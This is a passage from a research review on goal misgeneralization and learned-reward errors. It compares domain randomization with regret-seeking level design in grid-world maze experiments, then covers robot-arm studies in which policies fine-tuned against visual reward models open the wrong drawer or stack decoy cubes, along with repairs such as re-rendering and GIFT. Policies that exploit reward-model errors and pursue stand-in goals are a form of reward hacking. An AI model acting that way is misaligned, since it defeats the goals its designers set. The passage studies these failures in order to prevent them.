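The definition uses "some policy" because a mouse heading for the corner may happen to cross the cheese on the way. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal is also optimal for the true goal.

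### What average-return training allows

In practice, training with domain randomization stops slightly short of the best average return. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that 0.5% of training levels are distinguishing, and that training stops within 0.01 of the best average. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses nothing in 99.5% of levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most 0.005 and training may stop with this policy. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing by a margin of 0.8, the same policy can lose more than 0.72 on average.

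The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalizes this calculation. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, $\beta$ their share in deployment and $\varepsilon$ the distance from the optimum at which training stops. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training could return a policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal in deployment but loses more than $\beta C$ of true return.

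The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. Which goal the policy learns also depends on which is easier for the network to learn. However, a policy that loses at least $C$ in every distinguishing level cannot be within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum once $\alpha C$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. With $C = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this rules out such a policy when more than 1.25% of levels are distinguishing. Drawing more levels from the same mixture leaves their share $\alpha$ unchanged, although longer training may reduce $\varepsilon$.

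### Minimizing the worst regret

The alternative is to choose the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi \max_e \Big[\max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi', e) - J_r(\pi, e)\Big]$$

The rarity of a level no longer matters. A mouse that loses 0.8 in one maze has a worst-case regret of at least 0.8, even if that maze makes up a millionth of the training distribution.

The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues guarantees that if training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution over the available levels. Because the policy can see the whole maze, one policy could behave optimally in every maze, so this minimum is zero. A policy within 0.01 of it therefore has a regret of at most 0.01 in every level, and so in any mixture of levels. Conversely, a policy within $\varepsilon$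 of optimal on every distribution must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

The guarantee weakens when the policy cannot see everything. Suppose the cheese in one level is hidden behind one of two closed doors and the mouse can open only one. No policy can keep its worst regret below 0.5 there, so a policy can have a regret of up to 0.5 in every other level and still be optimal under the objective, even where the mouse could do perfectly. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) observed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that training keeps returning to levels where no further improvement is possible, and learning stagnates. Their refined objective lets the policy keep improving in other levels.

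Maximizing the worst return instead of minimizing the worst regret does not work, because walls cut the cheese off in some mazes. Every policy scores zero there, so these mazes have the lowest possible return but no regret. About 18% of ordinary mazes are unsolvable, but when Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained policies on the lowest-return levels, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the selected levels for most training mixtures. The policies failed even when the cheese was in the corner.

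### Searching for high-regret levels

*Unsupervised environment design* turns the worst-case objective into a training method: one algorithm chooses levels while the policy learns to solve them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomization as the special case in which the level designer samples levels at random, without favoring any. A regret-seeking designer instead looks for levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible one.

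Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods. The simpler one, a form of prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It repeatedly samples new levels from the ordinary training mixture, estimates the policy's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates. The policy trains only on stored levels. The second method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the new versions if their estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls and the mouse but not the cheese, so ACCEL could make variants of a distinguishing level it had already found but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

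The researchers measured regret in two ways. The practical estimate is the highest return that any attempt at the level has achieved, minus the policy's current average return. The exact calculation replaces the highest achieved return with the best possible return, which a path-finding program can compute in a small maze but not in most realistic environments.

### Three grid worlds

The experiments used three worlds on a 15 by 15 grid, including the outer wall. About a quarter of the inner squares were walls, and the policy saw the entire grid.

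| World | True goal | Stand-in goal | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

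Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested each policy on 256 distinguishing levels. The classification is approximate because a maze with the cheese away from the corner is occasionally unsolvable and so cannot separate the goals.

At shares below those in the last column, the policies trained with domain randomization kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal. They still solved ordinary levels. In the distinguishing levels, they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

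A lack of examples does not explain the failures. A run in the corner world drew 256 levels per update over roughly 6,100 updates, or about 1.6 million levels. When 1% of levels had the cheese moved, the policy met around 16,000 such mazes and still did not reliably learn to look for the cheese.

The thresholds of 1% and 10% depend on the details of the experiment. In the dish world, the policy's input showed the dish's position in six channels and the cheese's in one, which made the dish easier to learn. When each had one channel, even domain randomization did fairly well with small shares of distinguishing levels. Longer training also helped a little. At a share of 0.1%, domain randomization in the dish world gradually stopped failing after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most regret-seeking methods achieved in 200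 million.

### What the regret-seeking methods achieved

In each world, some regret-seeking methods learned the right goal at shares where domain randomization did not. In the corner world, all of them succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. The regret-seeking methods took about twice as long to run as domain randomization, because they had to evaluate levels that the policy did not train on.

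The regret-based methods worked by changing the mixture of training levels. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere and almost none when it is in the corner, so levels with the cheese elsewhere accumulate in the store. But the methods must find these levels first. If only 0.001% of generated levels are of this kind, level replay would sample only about 30 of them in an entire run of the corner world. ACCEL can make many variants of each one, which probably explains much of its advantage.

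When there were no distinguishing levels, neither method had any to store. ACCEL overcame this when Abdel Sadek and colleagues let its edits move the cheese to a random position. This works only if the simulator can generate the relevant variation. For the drawer-opening robot, a designer that can change only the friction will never find a kitchen where "open the middle drawer" and "open the drawer nearest the gripper" refer to different drawers.

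In a further test in the corner world, the distinguishing levels had the cheese only in a limited region near the corner. Policies trained with regret-seeking methods sometimes still learned to find it anywhere, but domain randomization scored poorly whatever the size of the region.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

In the keys-and-chests world, ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than domain randomization because the designer underestimated the best possible return. When a level has only three chests, a policy seldom opens many of them by chance. If the best attempt so far opened one chest and the policy usually opens one, the estimated regret is zero, even though opening all three may be possible. The designer then passes over that level and picks others from which the policy can learn less. The bad estimates hurt ACCEL more than level replay, apparently because ACCEL's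 edits gave it more freedom to follow them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a value network, which predicts future reward, might improve the estimate. But *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that in CoinRun the agent's value network predicted about the same reward whether or not a coin was visible, so it had not learned the true goal either.

Estimating regret accurately is still an open problem. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that current approximations fail to identify challenging levels, and propose one that does better in their tests. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably, which avoids estimating regret. That rule could miss distinguishing levels, because a mouse that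 always runs to the corner may almost never solve them.

### If the reward is wrong in the rare levels

The theorems and experiments rely on a reward that correctly favours the cheese in distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and warn that in practice rewards may be wrong in such edge cases. A learned reward makes this more likely, because if all the reward data come from mazes with the cheese in the corner, the reward model may have learned to reward reaching the corner.

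The consequences below are deductions from the two theorems, not published results. The second theorem holds for any reward function, including a wrong one. Suppose that when the cheese is away from the corner, the reward model gives 1 for reaching the corner and 0.9 for reaching the cheese. The true rewards are 0 for the corner and 1 for the cheese, and the mouse can reach only one of the two. If it chooses the cheese in a share $f$ of its attempts and the corner in the rest, its learned regret is $0.1f$. Training that limits this regret to 0.01 therefore requires $f \le 0.1$, so in every such maze the mouse must run to the corner at least 90% of the time.

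Training on average return would more easily allow the right behaviour. If these mazes make up 0.5% of training, always choosing the cheese lowers the average learned return by only $0.005 \times 0.1 = 0.0005$, well within a tolerance of 0.01. Training could therefore still produce a mouse that looks for cheese, but wouldn't guarantee it. Because domain randomization responds weakly to rare levels, it partly protects against errors in their rewards, though the same weak response is a drawback when those rewards are correct.

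The theorem remains useful if the reward model is accurate everywhere. If no policy's learned return differs from its true return by more than $\eta$ in any level, then a learned regret of at most $\varepsilon$ means a true regret of at most $\varepsilon + 2\eta$. But $\eta$ is the largest error over all policies and levels, so it can be large even when the average error on held-out data is low. In the example, $\eta$ is 1, so the bound puts no useful limit on the true regret.

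### Would the level designer seek out reward errors?

A designer that relies on a reward model looks for mazes with high *learned* regret. Whether this search leads it to the model's errors depends on whether the policy already exploits them. The table shows four ways a reward model might score a maze with the cheese away from the corner, and how the designer should respond in each case to a mouse that runs to the corner.

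| Learned scores | Learned regret of the mouse | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese 1, corner 0 | 1 | The designer repeats the level and the mouse learns to seek the cheese |
| Cheese 0, corner 1 | 0 | The designer drops the level and the mouse keeps running to the corner |
| Cheese 0, corner 0 | 0 | The designer drops the level and the mouse keeps running to the corner |
| Cheese 1, corner 0, a certain dead end 1.5 | 1.5 | The designer repeats the level and the mouse learns to seek the dead end |

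In the last row, the designer would choose the faulty level over a correctly scored one, because the error makes the possible improvement look larger. It would keep choosing such levels until the policy learned to exploit the error, which would lower the regret. So a regret-seeking designer would probably over-sample errors that the policy has not yet exploited and skip those it already exploits. Levels with an error too rare to affect training under domain randomization could then make up a large part of training. Clipping the scores at 1 would remove the faulty level's advantage, but the dead end would still score as well as the cheese.

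The designer would also favor levels with noisy scores. In practice, the estimate of regret is the gap between the best attempt's score and the average score. If the scores of an unchanging policy follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 20 attempts will be about 0.19 above the average. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap is about 0.56. The designer would count that gap as regret and keep choosing levels where the reward model is inconsistent, even if the policy had nothing left to learn there.

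In the cube-stacking experiment by Luo and colleagues, adding blue decoys to the near-red ones stopped the robot from stacking the wrong cube. The same setup could test whether this benefit survives when a designer selects cases with high learned regret. A robot that always takes the correct cube has high learned regret only in the near-red cases, where Robometer gives higher scores to the decoy's position. The designer would therefore probably choose those cases more often, which might undo the benefit of the mixture.

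Engineers could use the same tendency to improve the reward data. If people checked the outcomes in the highest-regret levels before the policy trained on them, they would find levels that expose a wrong goal and many errors the policy had yet to exploit. People would still need to check a random sample of levels to catch the errors the policy already exploits.

### The closest tests so far

No maze experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested either argument with a learned reward. The question already matters in practice, because *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) applies the regret-seeking approach to language models. The method estimates regret from differences in reward, then generates variations on the prompts with the highest estimates.

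The nearest recent analogue is *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which trained one language model to write tasks and another to answer them, with a reward model scoring the answers. The task writer received more reward when the answers scored lower, so it was trained to find tasks with low scores rather than high regret. The system then kept the tasks whose answers varied most in score. That variation can come from real differences in quality or from an inconsistent reward model.

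With a fixed reward model, progress levelled off after three rounds. When Chu and colleagues updated the reward model in each round, the system kept improving through round ten, and finished 4.4 points higher on open-ended tasks and 1.7 higher on tasks with checkable answers. They conclude that the fixed model's scores no longer separated good answers from bad ones. This fits the concern about reward errors but doesn't confirm it, because the benchmark scores don't show whether the chosen tasks contained more scoring errors than random tasks would. They also stopped each run when its average score began to fall, so the results don't show how much damage further training against the fixed model would have done.

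Harder tasks do not always come with worse training signals. In *VisPlay* (2025), where a model writes questions about images and generates its own answer labels, the estimated accuracy of those labels fell from 72% to 61% as the questions got harder. In *D²Evo* (2026), the questions also got harder, but the share of questions where the majority answer agreed with a stronger model's answer rose from 64.5% in the first round to 76.5% in the third. Both papers measure the quality of generated answers, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

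### What grid worlds leave open

The researchers knew the stand-in goal in each grid world in advance, but nobody has a list of the stand-in goals that a policy might learn in a real kitchen. Without that list, nobody can measure the share of distinguishing levels in the training set. The 1% and 10% thresholds also shifted with the policy's input and the length of training, so they are poor guides for a robot.

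Like the simulations of inverse reinforcement learning, the grids include no unfamiliar objects or camera images. The policy receives each maze as a set of exact yes-or-no maps, so moving the cheese creates a new arrangement but not a new kind of input.

These experiments would need only small changes to test the reward question directly. Researchers could fit a reward model to comparisons from mazes with the cheese in the corner, train policies against it with domain randomization and with a regret-seeking designer, and measure how often each policy reaches the cheese when the cheese is elsewhere. They could then repeat this with a few off-corner mazes in the reward data. Each of the original training runs took less than two hours on one graphics processor.

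## Robot experiments: randomized physics and learned visual rewards

Robot experiments include friction, contact and camera images, which the maze experiments left out. Researchers who randomize a robot's physics usually score it with a hand-written formula based on the positions and speeds recorded in the simulator. The formula stays correct when the robot gets heavier or the floor more slippery. These experiments therefore show what wider training achieves when the reward has no errors, which makes them a control for experiments with learned rewards.

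### Randomized physics with hand-written rewards

In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained a simulated quadrotor to balance an upside-down pendulum. One policy trained with fixed physics. For another, the simulator redrew the mass, inertia and motor response times every ten episodes, scaling each by up to 10% either way. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomized physics, the fixed-physics policy averaged a reward of about 440 and the randomized one about 643, or 46% more. The randomized policy had scored slightly less during training (398 against 428) because it practised under changing conditions. The test gap is unlikely to be luck, since changing only the random seed in a simpler hovering task varied the final score by about 7%.

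A variation of 10% is modest, and the test varied the same quantities as the training. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of widening the range in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*. They trained three standard algorithms on 18 simulated tasks, such as walking and spinning an object with a finger. The algorithms were PPO, which learns only from fresh attempts; SAC, which also reuses old ones; and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the physics and plans with it. They trained each algorithm without randomization and with four widths of randomization. The narrowest range multiplied masses by 0.85 to 1.15 and the widest by 0.5 to 1.8, with comparable ranges for damping, motor strength, friction and limb length. They then tested the policies in 15 fixed environments close to the normal settings and 15 shifted ones,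 in which masses, for example, were 15% to 30% above or below normal.

All three algorithms could benefit from randomization, and none benefited consistently more than the others. But performance did not improve steadily as the training range widened. The two widest ranges included all the shifted test environments, yet training on them did not reliably beat training on the two narrower ranges, which left out some or all of those environments. In the finger-spinning task, policies trained on the narrowest range did well in the shifted environments even though that range included none of them.

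Hamed and colleagues suggest that a wider range makes the learning problem harder and leaves less training experience in each part of the range. If the five settings vary independently, only about one draw in 600 from the widest range would put all five inside the narrowest range. The same effect loosened Chen and colleagues' bound, where a wider range reduced the probability of drawing an environment near the real one. Hamed and colleagues' evidence is limited because all the tests took place in simulation, and the transfer results come from the best training run in each condition, which hides how often training went badly.

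Some researchers let the computer choose the range. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, point out that a range that is too wide fills training with unsolvable environments, while one that is too narrow leaves the policy fragile. Their method trains the policy $\pi$ and the sampling distribution $p$ together:

$$\max_{p,\,\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{e\sim p}\big[J(\pi,e)\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(p)$$

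Here $\mathcal{H}(p)$ is the entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out it is, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to entropy. The first term of the objective favours environments that the policy can solve, and the entropy term favours covering as many as possible. A further term stops the distribution from changing abruptly. Curtis and colleagues report that policies trained this way were more robust than those trained by earlier methods with simpler learned distributions. Their tests included a real robot arm that had to fit a gear onto a shaft without knowing exactly how the gear sat in its grip.

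With a learned reward, this method could oversample environments where the reward model overrates the policy. Under the method's objective, the best sampling distribution for a given policy draws each environment in proportion to $e^{J(\pi,e)/\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the reward model overrates the policy's behaviour in one kitchen by 0.3, training would draw that kitchen about 20 times as often, relative to the others, as it would with correct scores. A designer that selects for high regret tends instead to drop environments where the policy already exploits an error.

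None of these three studies can show whether randomization protects against reward errors, because the rewards they used had no errors. In the earlier bound, the terms for under-scoring and over-scoring are therefore zero, and the studies concern $G$, the loss from not knowing the physics.

### Fine-tuning a robot against a visual reward model

In the drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues studied the opposite combination, a learned reward with very little variation in the task. They started with a policy learned from demonstrations and adjusted all 252 million parameters of its motion generator over about 5,000 attempts. At the end of each attempt, Robometer received eight camera frames and the instruction, and estimated the probability of success. That estimate was the only reward. The control runs instead used the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward.

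The simulator also classified the test attempts, so the reward model had no part in judging the results. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer opened by at least 54 mm. It was a wrong-drawer failure if it did not succeed and the upper drawer, which started partly open, opened more than 20 mm further. The table gives changes in percentage points from the starting rates of 17.2% for successes and 14.1% for wrong-drawer failures, with 95% intervals.

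| Reward used in training | Training runs | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

Every run with the Robometer reward raised wrong-drawer failures by at least 9.2 points, while runs with the completion reward raised them by at most 4.1. Three more runs with each reward showed the same clear separation. RoboReward-8B, Lee and colleagues' reward model, raised wrong-drawer failures by almost the same amount as Robometer and increased successes less, so the fault is not unique to Robometer.

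Robometer's published recipe did not help. It penalizes the robot for every step, adds the model's estimate of progress, and ends the episode once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, that probability passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. It also passed 0.6 earlier in the failures, on average at step 236 out of 300, compared with step 295 in the successes, so the robot was penalized less for opening the wrong drawer.

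Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second cabinet layout and a starting policy that had already trained against learned rewards. They compared the same test attempts before and after training. Across five Robometer runs, 302 fumbles became successes and another 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures. The success rate rose steadily despite the new wrong-drawer failures, because most of them replaced fumbles rather than successes.

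Stopping training early would not have avoided the rise in wrong-drawer failures. At four successive checkpoints on the second layout, these failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points, while successes had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4. The Robometer policies had moved about as far from the starting policy as those trained on the completion signal, so how far they moved does not explain the difference.

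### The same policies on a real arm

Luo and colleagues built a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet and ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm with no further training. In each of 120 rounds, they tested the starting policy, a Robometer policy and a completion policy once each, in random order.

The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer policies and 10.0% for the completion policies. The 14.2-point gap between the Robometer and completion policies has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. That interval is wide, but every Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer more often than any completion policy. The three Robometer policies did so 9, 11 and 9 times in 40 trials each, and the three completion policies did so 3, 5 and 4 times. The starting policy succeeded in 10.8% of trials, the Robometer policies in 17.5% and the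 completion policies in 20.0%.

The real cabinet matched the simulated one, including the drawer openings and camera positions, so these trials tested the move to real friction and motors but not to a new kitchen. They still show that a habit learned from a faulty reward in simulation can work on a real robot.

### How a good accuracy figure hid the fault

Robometer's 85% success in ranking the starting policy's successes above its failures is a standard accuracy measure called the AUROC. Since 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-drawer failures and 352 were other failures, the figure is a weighted average:

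$$0.850 \approx \frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914$$

Robometer's AUROC was 0.539, near chance, for wrong-drawer failures and 0.914 for all other failures. If it had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Something close to this happened on the second layout, where the AUROC across all collected attempts was 0.813 overall but 0.372, worse than chance, for wrong-drawer failures. Of the 16 highest-scored attempts there, 13 had opened the wrong drawer.

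To find the cause, Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 stored attempts with different instructions. Under "pick up the cup", the average score fell to between 0.01 and 0.02 for every outcome. Under "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer's score therefore depended on the type of task but not, in any useful way, on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward-8B had the same weakness.

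This matters for domain randomization because the error probably does not depend on friction, mass or motor strength. The same error would occur in any kitchen where the cabinets have several drawers, so training in more of these kitchens would not average it out. Luo and colleagues instead recommend adding examples to the reward data that show a robot performing the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

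### Why successes and wrong-drawer failures grew together

The earlier reweighting formula, $\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$, explains how a reward model can raise the success rate and a serious failure at once. It follows from what the penalized training maximizes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one attempt $\tau$ to another cannot improve the total, so the quantity $r(\tau) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$ must be the same for all attempts. This gives the formula.

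Suppose that a starting policy succeeds in 17% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 14% and fumbles in 69%. A reward model scores every success 0.60, every wrong-drawer failure 0.58 and every fumble 0.20. With $\beta = 0.5$, multiplying each share by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives

$$0.17\,e^{1.2} = 0.564, \qquad 0.14\,e^{1.16} = 0.447, \qquad 0.69\,e^{0.4} = 1.029$$

They add up to 2.040, so the new shares are about 28%, 22% and 50%. The share of wrong-drawer failures grows by more than half, although the reward model scores them below successes. Under a heavy penalty, this happens because their score of 0.58 is far above the average of 0.32.

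The next table continues the example with lighter penalties. The last column changes only the score of wrong-drawer failures, from 0.58 to 0.62. Each entry gives the shares of successes, wrong-drawer failures and fumbles.

| Penalty | Wrong drawer scored 0.58 | Wrong drawer scored 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17%, 14%, 69% | 17%, 14%, 69% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 28%, 22%, 50% | 27%, 23%, 50% |
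| $\beta = 0.1$ | 57%, 39%, 4% | 48%, 48%, 4% |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 77%, 23%, 0% | 31%, 69%, 0% |

At first the two columns are nearly identical, because both outcomes are replacing fumbles. Once the fumbles have gone, successes and wrong-drawer failures can only replace each other, and a difference of 0.02 determines which becomes more common. In the last column, successes rise from 17% to 48% and then fall to 31%, so engineers who stopped watching at 48% would have concluded that the reward model worked.

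Luo and colleagues observed this later decline in a simpler set-up, where training chose only which of 24 fixed noise sequences the motion generator started from. In one run against Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. These runs started from the policy for which Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures above successes.

The formula also predicted the size of the changes reasonably well. For the main drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts until the average score had risen as much as it did in training. This raised successes by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2 points. Actual training raised them by 10.0 and 10.2 points over all eight runs. The formula can only shift probability among things the starting policy already does, so it misses any new behaviour that training creates.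 It also overestimated the gains from some other rewards. In one case, it predicted that successes would rise by 27.7 points, but they rose by 15.5.

### Three placements of two cubes

The cube-stacking task was a harder test of the formula because Luo and colleagues made their predictions before training. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so the alternative to stacking the decoy was stacking the target, not fumbling. Wrong stacks should therefore increase only if they score higher than correct stacks.

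With the target in the first position and a near-red decoy in the second, stacks of the decoy averaged 0.67 and stacks of the target 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase, and they rose from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, the target averaged 0.73 and the decoy 0.52. Luo and colleagues predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. Wrong stacks also disappeared, as predicted, in the third placement, the mixture of near-red and blue decoys described earlier. Training on true success removed wrong stacks in all three placements.

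Of these experiments, the mixture of decoys comes closest to domain randomization under a learned reward. In the second position, a stacked blue decoy averaged only 0.17, which is why the blue cases outweighed the near-red ones. Luo and colleagues compared two versions of the formula. The target's share of stacks should have fallen with the near-red decoy if the policy could respond to each colour separately, but risen with both decoys if it made one choice of position for both colours. The share rose by 52 points with the near-red decoy and 47 with the blue one. This agrees with the earlier deduction that averaging removes an environment-specific error if the policy does not treat the environments differently.

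### What nobody has tested about mixing placements

No full fine-tuning run moved the target between the two positions, so the experiments do not show what randomizing the positions would do. Robometer's average scores with the near-red decoy suggest that it would not be enough:

| Layout | Stack from the first position | Stack from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target first, decoy second | Target, 0.55 | Decoy, 0.67 |
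| Decoy first, target second | Decoy, 0.52 | Target, 0.73 |

The second position scores higher in both layouts. A policy that ignores colour would learn to take the cube in that position, and so would a policy that identifies the target perfectly but pursues the highest score. If the two layouts were equally common and training had the same effect in each as it did separately, wrong stacks would rise from about 19% of attempts before training to about 34%. The averages come from only a few dozen stacks, so this forecast is rough.

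The effect of randomizing position and colour together is harder to predict. When the decoy is blue, a policy must use colour to find the target in both positions, so training would reward using it. The policy might then learn to seek the bright red cube and so reject near-red decoys too. Or it might seek the target when the decoy is blue but take the second position when the decoy is near-red, which is exactly the behaviour that Robometer's scores reward.

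Results from the simpler set-up with 24 noise sequences give some reason to worry about the second possibility. In the stacking version, training balanced the two decoy colours, and the choice of sequence could depend on the first camera image. The tests placed the target in either position. Of five runs against Robometer, two clearly increased wrong stacks with the near-red decoy and reduced them with the blue one. Four other runs used LIV, an older model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction. All four increased wrong stacks with the blue decoy, by 21 to 35 out of 64 attempts, and made correct stacks rarer.

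Wrong stacks therefore still increased under one of the colours in six of these nine runs, despite the colour mixture. These runs differ from the full fine-tuning experiment in several ways, so they do not show why the mixture protected the policy in one case and not the other. There were also no single-colour runs for comparison, so the increase might have been larger without the mixture.

Researchers could settle the question by fine-tuning the full policy with the target in random positions and the decoys in many colours, once with Robometer as the reward and once with the true outcome. If wrong stacks became more common only with Robometer, and mainly in the layouts where it overrates them, the policy would have learned to recognize the error. A similar experiment could randomize only the friction and the cubes' masses, which should have little effect if Robometer's scores depend on the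 cubes' appearance and position.

### Checking the reward before training

The formula also gives engineers a test that takes little work. They run the starting policy once, label each attempt by its outcome, and score all the attempts with the reward model. They then compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts those failures could replace. If the failures have the higher average, the formula predicts that training will make them more common.

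The test's predictions were correct in all nine full fine-tuning studies by Luo and colleagues, although they made two of them only after training. The test needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with about 5,000 for a single training run. It also works without a simulator if people label the videos. On the real arm, the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all its attempts, so the test would have given a warning there too.

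Engineers who plan to randomize training could run the same test separately in each kind of environment. If the failure scores too high in all of them, more variety is unlikely to help. If it scores too high in only a few, variety might help, provided the policy does not learn to recognize those few. The test only works if someone already knows which failure to look for and the starting policy sometimes produces it.

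### Repairing the reward instead of the training conditions

When the test gives a warning, Luo and colleagues change the reward. In both tasks, the wrong-object failure gets its score by moving an object the instruction does not mention. Their repair removes that movement from the pictures before Robometer scores them. After each attempt, the computer restores the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, puts every unmentioned object back where it started, and renders the pictures again. The same Robometer then scores the new pictures with the same instruction. An attempt that opened the upper drawer now looks like one in which the robot moved its arm and no drawer opened.

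On the starting policy's drawer attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new scores raised successes by 14.1 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, with an interval of ±3.7. Training on the simulator's completion signal gave almost the same results. In the stacking placement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks disappeared and correct ones rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies.

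In one control experiment, rendering the pictures again without putting anything back did not help, and wrong stacks still made up 37% to 71% of attempts. Another used a simpler rule that gave no reward if any unmentioned object moved by more than 1 mm. This rule would have denied reward to 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful drawer attempts, because they had nudged another drawer too far. Training on it reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

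Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score that an attempt received under the instruction for the other drawer. This made things worse, because the difference was usually higher for wrong-drawer failures than for successes. Re-rendering worked, and so did multiplying Robometer's score by the output of a small classifier trained on the simulator's record of successes and failures. On the second cabinet layout, training on the product raised successes by 15.5 points and left wrong-drawer failures about the same. Training on the classifier alone did just as well, so Robometer contributed nothing measurable.

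Re-rendering needs no labels, but it needs the position of every object from the simulator and a list of the objects named in the instruction. It also assumes that success never depends on moving anything else. If a robot has to push a box aside to reach the drawer, putting the box back in the rendered image would show the arm passing through it. Re-rendering removes only one kind of error. It would not stop a reward model from overrating a drawer that is opened only halfway or hard enough to break it.

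### Translating new objects into familiar ones

Amin and colleagues address the other weakness of learned robot rewards, which is that they score objects unreliably if those objects were never in the data. Like re-rendering, their method, GIFT, keeps the reward model fixed and changes what it scores. It also requires no extra demonstrations or retraining.

The method first infers what the person wanted. A language model, GPT-4o, receives descriptions of the person's demonstrations next to ordinary robot movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path to the goal. From the contrast, it writes a general aim, for example "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics". When the robot meets a new scene, the language model uses that aim to match each new object to one from the training scenes, or labels it a distractor. If the aim is to pack art supplies and the demonstrations used a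 paintbrush, then modelling clay counts as a paintbrush and a toothbrush counts as a distractor. The old reward model scores the translated scene:

$$\tilde r(\xi) = \hat r\big(f(\xi)\big)$$

Here $\xi$ is the robot's path through the new scene and $f$ replaces the objects but keeps the robot's movements.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT in simulation on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. For each scene, they took 250 pairs of trajectories and checked how often the reward gave the higher score to the trajectory the person would prefer. They compared GIFT with matching by image similarity, matching by similarity of the objects' descriptions, and GPT-4o without the inferred aim. GIFT was the most accurate on all four tasks, beating the next best method by about 20% when packing a backpack or storing things in a drawer, and by about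 7% when carrying a mug or sweeping up a spill.

The other methods' errors show why it helped. Image and text similarity both placed a toothbrush close to a paintbrush and modelling clay far from it, and a paper ring close to a diamond ring. Even using the test answers to choose the best cut-off for "similar enough" only exchanged one kind of mistake for another. On a real Franka arm, with demonstrations recorded on that arm, the GIFT reward favoured packing the clay and storing a phone over the distractors.

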